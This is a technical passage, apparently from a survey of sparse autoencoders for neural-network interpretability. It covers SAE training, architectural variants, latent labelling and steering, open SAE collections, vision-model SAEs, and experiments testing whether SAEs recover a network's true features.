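An SAE is trained on activations from one place in the network. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the activation at each token, rescales the activations to a standard average size and feeds them to the SAE in shuffled batches. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. A university group can afford smaller runs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 74,000 to 131,000 latents on 500 million tokens, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

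Some latents "die" during training, meaning that they output zero on every input. Small changes to a dead latent's weights have no effect on the loss, so training with a ReLU cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Another remedy is to add a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient.

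The standard loss does not depend on how the network later uses the activation. A latent's effect on the output can therefore serve as an independent test, but a small reconstruction error may affect information that matters a great deal to later layers. To address this problem, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave some of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* a short second round of training, in which the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation inside the language model and the loss also measured how much the model's predictions changed.

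### ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

An L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1, a true strength of 2 and λ = 0.4. An activation of 2 has no reconstruction error but adds a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An activation of 1.8 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.76, made up of 0.04 from the squared error and 0.72 from the penalty, so the SAE learns to output 1.8. The penalty is meant to limit which latents are active, but it also shrinks the values of those that are. Newer variants separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength.

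A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher controls sparsity directly by choosing k, so the SAE needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The table shows the results of applying the three functions to the same four encoder values, with JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5.

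| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before σ | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents and ignores their values. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the count and a target. They also penalise latents that are active too often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent that responded to more than 10% of tokens.

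TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether a comma or the key word in a legal argument. BatchTopK instead fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK improves reconstruction over TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B are mixed when measured by the damage to the model's predictions. The number of active latents can matter more than the variant. In one test they describe, on artificial data made from 128 known directions, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with k = 20 active latents and 23.4% with k = 50.

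Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a problem with large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found that latents split as a dictionary grows. A dictionary of 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had many more. A related effect is absorption. If a dictionary has latents for "animal" and "dog", a text about a dog should activate both, but the SAE incurs a smaller penalty if the "dog" direction includes the "animal" part and the "animal" latent stays inactive. The "animal" latent then responds only to animals other than dogs, so its label is misleading.

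A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and groups them into nested dictionaries, such as the first thousand latents, the first four thousand, and the full set. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss sums their errors. The smallest dictionary has no separate "dog" latent, so its "animal" latent has to respond to dogs as well. Google DeepMind adopted the technique to correct flaws in its earlier SAEs, though McDougall and colleagues still list its effect on splitting as an open question.

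### 4,096 latents from 512 neurons

Shortly after Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable latents in language models, Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a very small model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of those neurons. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

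To measure how much this dictionary captured, they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's copies and had the model predict text. The prediction error rose by 21% of the amount it rises when the MLP's activations are all set to zero, which they describe as the SAE recovering 79% of what the MLP contributes. The largest dictionary, trained with a weaker penalty, recovered 94.5%. They expect the remainder to be a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would need more latents than the one before.

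One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. No neuron responds to Arabic in a similar way. Bricken and colleagues checked the 20 top-activating examples of every neuron and found only one piece of Arabic. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the latent's direction.

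The latent is less precise when it responds weakly. At its lowest activations, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% at activations above 5. The latent also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix that means "the", which has a different latent in the dictionary.

### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so language models write the labels. Usually, a model receives excerpts on which a latent is active, with the activation strength marked, and describes in a sentence what they have in common. This description is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers have a model predict the latent's activation on new text from the description alone.

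To score a latent's label, Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to predict the latent's activation strength at every token of 60 short excerpts (540 tokens in total), then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and true values. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which the model has to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a shuffled list. Rarely active latents tended to score slightly better than frequently active ones.

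In another test, Claude used the labels to predict which output tokens each latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. This test is stricter because Claude had written the labels from the inputs alone.

Human judgement agreed with the automatic scores. One of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The sample was small and there was only one rater, but the gap was very wide.

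These tests drew examples from the whole range of activations, which avoids the known weakness of labels based only on top-activating examples. But a good score does not show that the latents are the network's own features. When Korznikov and colleagues kept decoder directions close to their random starting points throughout training, the latents still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones.

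A researcher who already has a concept in mind can quickly find candidate latents for it by running the SAE on texts with and without the concept and picking the latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. This is the difference in means again, computed on the SAE's codes instead of the network's activations.

### Clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer with an SAE is to use a latent's decoder direction as the steering vector. Clamping goes further and sets the latent to a chosen value, whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, which follows Templeton and colleagues:

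1. Encode the activation h to get the code z, and decode it to get the copy ĥ.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.
3. Replace the chosen latent's entry in z with a fixed value α.
4. Decode the edited code and add e.

The model then continues with the result. If z_j is the latent's original value and d_j its direction, the four steps amount to

h′ = h + (α − z_j) × d_j

This is activation steering with a strength that depends on the input. If the latent is already at α, nothing is added, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount every time.

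In the small example, the activation (0.5, 2.598) has the sparse code (2, 3, 0). Clamping latent 2 to zero subtracts 3 × f2 and gives (2, 0), exactly the activation of an input with only concept 1. Directional ablation uses the activation's dot product with f2, which is 2, so it subtracts only 2 × f2 and gives (1.5, 0.866). Clamping works better here because the SAE's code has separated the two overlapping concepts. With the cruder code (0.5, 2, 0) from the encoder whose rows are f1, f2 and f3, clamping gives the same result as ablation.

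That cruder code also shows why step 4 adds the error back. It rebuilds the activation as (−0.5, 1.732), which is off by (1, 0.866). If the model received only the edited copy, it would get (0.5, 0), and any change in its output could come from the missing error rather than the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that restoring the error isolates the edit but does not make the edited activation natural.

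*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen language models, includes a practical example of steering with a decoder direction. A Qwen3 model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The new answer was entirely in English. The team chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the repair works.

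### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

The one-layer model was so small that many researchers doubted the method would work on a model in commercial use. Templeton and colleagues addressed this doubt by training three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning that the squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the SAE always returned the average activation.

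Making the dictionary larger brought diminishing returns. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working latents. Some of the "dead" latents may just represent things that appear less than once in 10 million tokens. The more common a concept was in the training text, the smaller a dictionary could be and still have a latent for it.

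The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations almost all occur on mentions of the bridge. According to Anthropic, these include passages in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The latent also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. That is good evidence that it represents the bridge rather than a particular string of characters.

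Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the label) to 3 (the label fits the text exactly). The strongest activations fitted the label very well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label gives a false sense of security, because the text is usually about something else when the latent is active. The label is still accurate for strong activations, which affect the output most, but anyone using the latent to detect mentions of the bridge would need a high threshold.

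Steering also confirmed the latent's label. When Anthropic increased the latent's activation, Claude's answers began to centre on the Golden Gate Bridge. The company briefly let the public talk to this version, which became known as Golden Gate Claude.

Other latents in the same dictionaries respond to errors in computer code, sarcasm, deception and flattery. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the last two. A model needs some representation of lying to recognise a lie in a novel, so finding one doesn't show that the model lies to its users.

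### Open collections of SAEs

Only Anthropic can study Claude's activations, so most other researchers work on models with public weights. Most of them cannot afford to train an SAE for every layer of such a model, but several companies have published collections of trained SAEs.

The largest open collection of SAEs is probably Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models. Its 2024 predecessor contained more than 400 SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 has at least 12 for every layer of every model, with separate versions for the original and the chat-tuned model. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce the collection, and that it knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The table compares Gemma Scope 2 with *Qwen-Scope*.

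| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
| Location | Residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer | Residual stream of every layer |
| Variant | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | TopK |
| Latents per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
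| Active latents per token | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |

*Qwen-Scope* contains 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, each layer has 5,120 units and an SAE has about 82,000 latents, so the SAE's encoder and decoder together hold roughly 840 million weights. One SAE for each of the model's 64 layers adds up to about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model has.

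Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which use a sparse code as SAEs do, but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder therefore describes a step of the computation rather than a state, which makes it easier to follow how latents in one layer influence those in the next.

### SAEs in vision models

The same architecture works on image models, because an SAE only needs vectors to copy. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on three image encoders: CLIP, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They used the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, from each of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

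They first checked whether the codes keep the information a classifier needs. They trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE's codes, then tested both on ImageNet and four other datasets containing the same kinds of object.

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
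| Pencil sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% |

In Olson and colleagues' eight tests on unfamiliar images, SAE codes improved accuracy in five and lowered it in three, including a drop of nine points for DINOv2 on artworks. With the ResNet, they lowered accuracy on all five collections. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that SAEs improve generalisation to unfamiliar images, but they do show that a sparse code can keep most of what a classifier uses. Where the codes helped, sparsity seems to have been the reason, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original vectors.

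A second test measured how well latents match categories that people use. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are arranged in a tree, where several kinds of whale, for example, come under "whale". For each latent, the researchers found the smallest branch containing all the classes that activate it, then calculated the share of that branch's classes that do so. If four classes activate a latent and the smallest branch containing them has five, the latent's coverage is 0.8.

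Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 latents (about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none of the encoder's own units. Most of the clear cases were in late layers. Layer 36 had 90 latents that each covered a whole group of classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. Latents in early layers were hardly active because the class token carries little information there.

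SAEs can also show whether a model that handles both images and text represents them in the same way. Olson and colleagues trained one on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. In one example, they asked the model to define a clock and, separately, to describe a photograph of one, using a prompt that didn't mention clocks. Many of the most active latents were the same both times. But the activations for the photograph came from the model's written description, so shared words could explain much of the overlap. The photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge are better evidence because the image itself activated the latent.

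To study image generators, the team trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. The SAE's latents therefore represent the prompt rather than the picture, though researchers can use them to steer the picture. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, many of the latents had no recognisable meaning.

A class token gives one vector per image, so finding which part of the picture a latent responds to takes an extra step. Olson and colleagues used relevancy maps, which highlight the regions responsible for a latent's activation. Ferrando and colleagues instead trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on activations from individual image positions in the encoders of the vision-language models Gemma 3 and InternVL3. These activations show the location directly. To label a latent, they gave the vision-language model the five images that activated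 it most, either with every patch where the latent was inactive blacked out or with a heat map overlaid to show where it was active.

To score each label, the researchers then had an image generator draw what it described and checked how often the latent responded more strongly to such a picture than to a random photograph. For a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, this happened 72% of the time with blacked-out images and 79% with heat maps. A meaningless label would score about 50%. The score depends on the generator as well as the label, since a correct label for an unusual texture fails if the generator can't draw it.

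## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders find the network's own features

An SAE's latents can have clear labels and rebuild activations well without matching the features the network uses. Whether they match is hard to check directly, because nobody has a list of a real network's features. Researchers have instead tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, compared them with deliberately weakened versions, and checked whether separate training runs produce the same latents.

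### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-unit activations from 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. The researchers trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones. They then compared every true feature with the closest decoder direction.

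When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

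Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. In a second dataset, the rarest features were present in about one activation in 316,000 and the most common in about one in 16. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

An SAE can rebuild much of a typical activation while missing more than 90% of the features, because some features occur far more often than others. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that scores well on variance can therefore still miss the rare features a researcher is looking for.

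One objection is that the artificial features occur independently, while real ones often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

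### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained SAEs with three weakened versions, using activations from real language models. The first version kept every decoder direction fixed at its random starting value. The second let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The third had a fixed random encoder and learned only the decoder and the activation threshold. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the network's features, all three should score much worse than a normal SAE.

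The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. For the probing score, the researchers chose the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it identified the concept. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts about Paris unchanged, such as its language.

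| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose directions stayed near their initial values was also nearly as interpretable as the normal one. The probing scores are less surprising than they look, because with about 74,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

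The version whose directions could still move gave the closest matches on interpretability and editing. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can turn that component any way within the space at right angles to the start. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out a close match between a latent and the feature, but the latent could still resemble the feature enough to be useful. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance explained fell from 0.79 to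 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Completely fixed directions did clearly worse. The variance explained fell to 0.57 (0.58 for a JumpReLU SAE), and the editing score fell to 0.55. The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the fixed directions were barely better than no edit. In the two other layers the researchers tested, even normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there are uninformative.

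Normal SAEs explained significantly more variance than the weakened versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. So training does teach an SAE something about the network, but several popular scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those scores rather than a verdict on SAEs, and recommend testing every new type of SAE against the weakened versions.

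### Different latents from different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs find the network's own features, two runs that differ only in their seed should produce much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one MLP layer of the small Pythia 160M model, training both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

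The latents come out in a different order each time, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other and maximises the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of latents qualified. For Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%.

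The exact threshold does not matter very much, because most pairs were either very similar or hardly alike. Some unmatched latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying the passages that activated the latent. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to explain.

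Agreement between runs fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs, even though TopK SAEs were the best at recovering known features in the artificial data. Agreement doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since a procedure could return the same wrong dictionary every time. But if a network has one definite set of features, two SAEs that share fewer than half of their latents cannot both have found the whole set.

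Using the same random seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on such networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several randomised versions. Some had new random weights throughout, some kept only the trained token embeddings, and some were the original models before training.

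For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

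The likely explanation is that even a random network gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "cat", and such a latent is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation with a control in which they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The same word never had the same vector twice, and the scores fell almost to chance.

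They also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each latent. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The SAEs had therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, even though their interpretability scores were similar.

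Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can learn more from a trained network than from a random one. They cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. Tests of a latent's effect on behaviour can also distinguish trained networks from random ones, because a random network cannot predict text. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent passed such a test.

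### Absorption: why one latent misses the word "short"

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role, comes from a fault in the training objective, so even an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly will learn the wrong features. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction w, both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "sand" gives the activation s, and "short" gives s + w, since it also starts with S.

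An SAE with decoder directions s and w would match the network. An SAE can instead learn s and the mixed direction (s + w)/√2, which also has length 1. The table compares the two SAEs' codes.

| Input | Activation | Code with directions s and w | Code with directions s and (s + w)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | s + w | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly. But for "short", the correct dictionary uses two active latents, with an L1 penalty of 2, while the mixed dictionary uses one, with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the mixed dictionary, whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

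*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words it responds to, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

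The researchers then checked whether the model depends on this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the latent for that word.

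They also trained SAEs on four artificial features whose directions were all at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared. A hierarchy in which one feature implies another is therefore enough to cause absorption, even if the features' directions don't overlap. Such hierarchies are common in language.

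Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents together take over from the general one, or where the general latent is still weakly active. Absorption is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because the latent's top-activating examples can all fit the label without revealing the cases it misses.

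### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that such a set of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones).

One test of completeness moves latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information. A latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE predicts the result fairly well, and latents below about 0.7 usually lower the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 fell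 below that threshold when compared with an SAE of 768 latents, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

Training bigger dictionaries may not solve this problem, because bigger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, whereas a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the dictionary of nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

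To look for such combinations in practice, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a much smaller dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

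The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The "Einstein" direction may therefore contain something specific to Einstein as well as the shared parts. Absorption would produce the same pattern, because an "Einstein" latent that fires in place of a "scientist" latent has to include the "scientist" direction.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a network has a unique set of features, and they advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. Neither experiment settles the question, because comparing dictionaries with one another cannot show which one matches the features the network uses. For the blue square, the responses of later layers would decide it. If they respond to blue the same way whatever the shape, the dictionary of six is the better description.

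### Archetypal and Matryoshka SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address the disagreement between runs. In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere, even where there are no real activations. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Since averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, the researchers group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from the average.

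Relaxed archetypal SAEs were tested only on vision models. For DINOv2, dictionary entries matched across four runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.542 with TopK SAEs and 0.927 with relaxed archetypal SAEs. Both explained about 89% of the variance, so the gain in stability came with almost no loss in reconstruction. However, some of this gain may come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode starts the weights at the same values in every run, so runs that use the same cluster centres begin with the same dictionary.

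Tests on collages give better evidence that the directions are also more accurate. Each collage showed four objects from a known set of 9 to 20. For each object, the researchers looked for the latent that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the best latents were right 94% of the time for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. The TopK result is weak, because a latent that never responded would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. These sets are tiny compared with the number of concepts in a language model, where the method still needs testing.

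Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using about 65,000 latents, of which an average of 40 were active. On the first-letter test, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE represented each letter with one latent on average, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

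This greatly reduces one fault, but the dictionary can still be wrong in other ways. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no hierarchy for the nesting to exploit, Matryoshka SAEs missed more than 90% of the features when these varied in frequency. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

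### Discovery without a unique dictionary

In another reply, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that the dictionary is not unique but argues that SAEs are useful anyway. It distinguishes between acting on concepts researchers already have in mind and finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and argues that most of the negative results come from tasks with known concepts. An SAE could still reveal an unexpected property that biases a model's outputs, or one that predicts a patient's health.

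This is a reasonable defence, because a researcher can test each suggestion separately. If a latent points to a real bias, the discovery stands even if another seed would have produced a different latent or the rest of the dictionary is incorrect. But the defence only covers what an SAE finds. An auditor who sees no latent for deception cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, since the latent may be missing from that run or another latent may have absorbed it.

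When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from nine random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, each new run will contain some latents that were absent from all earlier runs.

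## The methods compared on the same language-model tasks

Activation steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both be used to detect a concept in a text and to steer a model towards it, so researchers can compare them directly. The main comparison is the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025). SAEs did worse than the difference in means on both tasks, and prompting the model steered it better than either. Later studies disagree about how much of this result is due to SAEs themselves and how much to the choice of latents.

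### The two tasks in AxBench

The benchmark uses two layers from each of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. For every layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents, so each concept comes with a latent that should represent it. The other trained methods learn each concept from 72 answers that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary answers written by the Gemma model.

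In the detection task, a method scores about 72 new texts for how strongly the concept is present. Some of the texts are deliberately misleading and use a related word in another sense. For the concept "river banks", such a text might be about savings banks. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. If two texts with the concept score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

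In the steering task, the model answers everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well the answer relates to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It ranges from 0 to 2, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0.

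Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring and published some of their steered answers. They activated a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. This answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they activated a latent for China and asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

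Feature visualisation cannot be used for either task. Detection needs a rule that scores any text, and steering needs a change to the activations, but feature visualisation only produces an input that excites a given direction. A researcher could run the synthesised text through the model and build a steering vector from its activations, but the benchmark would then test a difference between prompts. Feature visualisation could still affect the results indirectly by correcting labels. Graham and colleagues found a latent with a misleading Neuronpedia label, and AxBench would score such a latent against the wrong concept.

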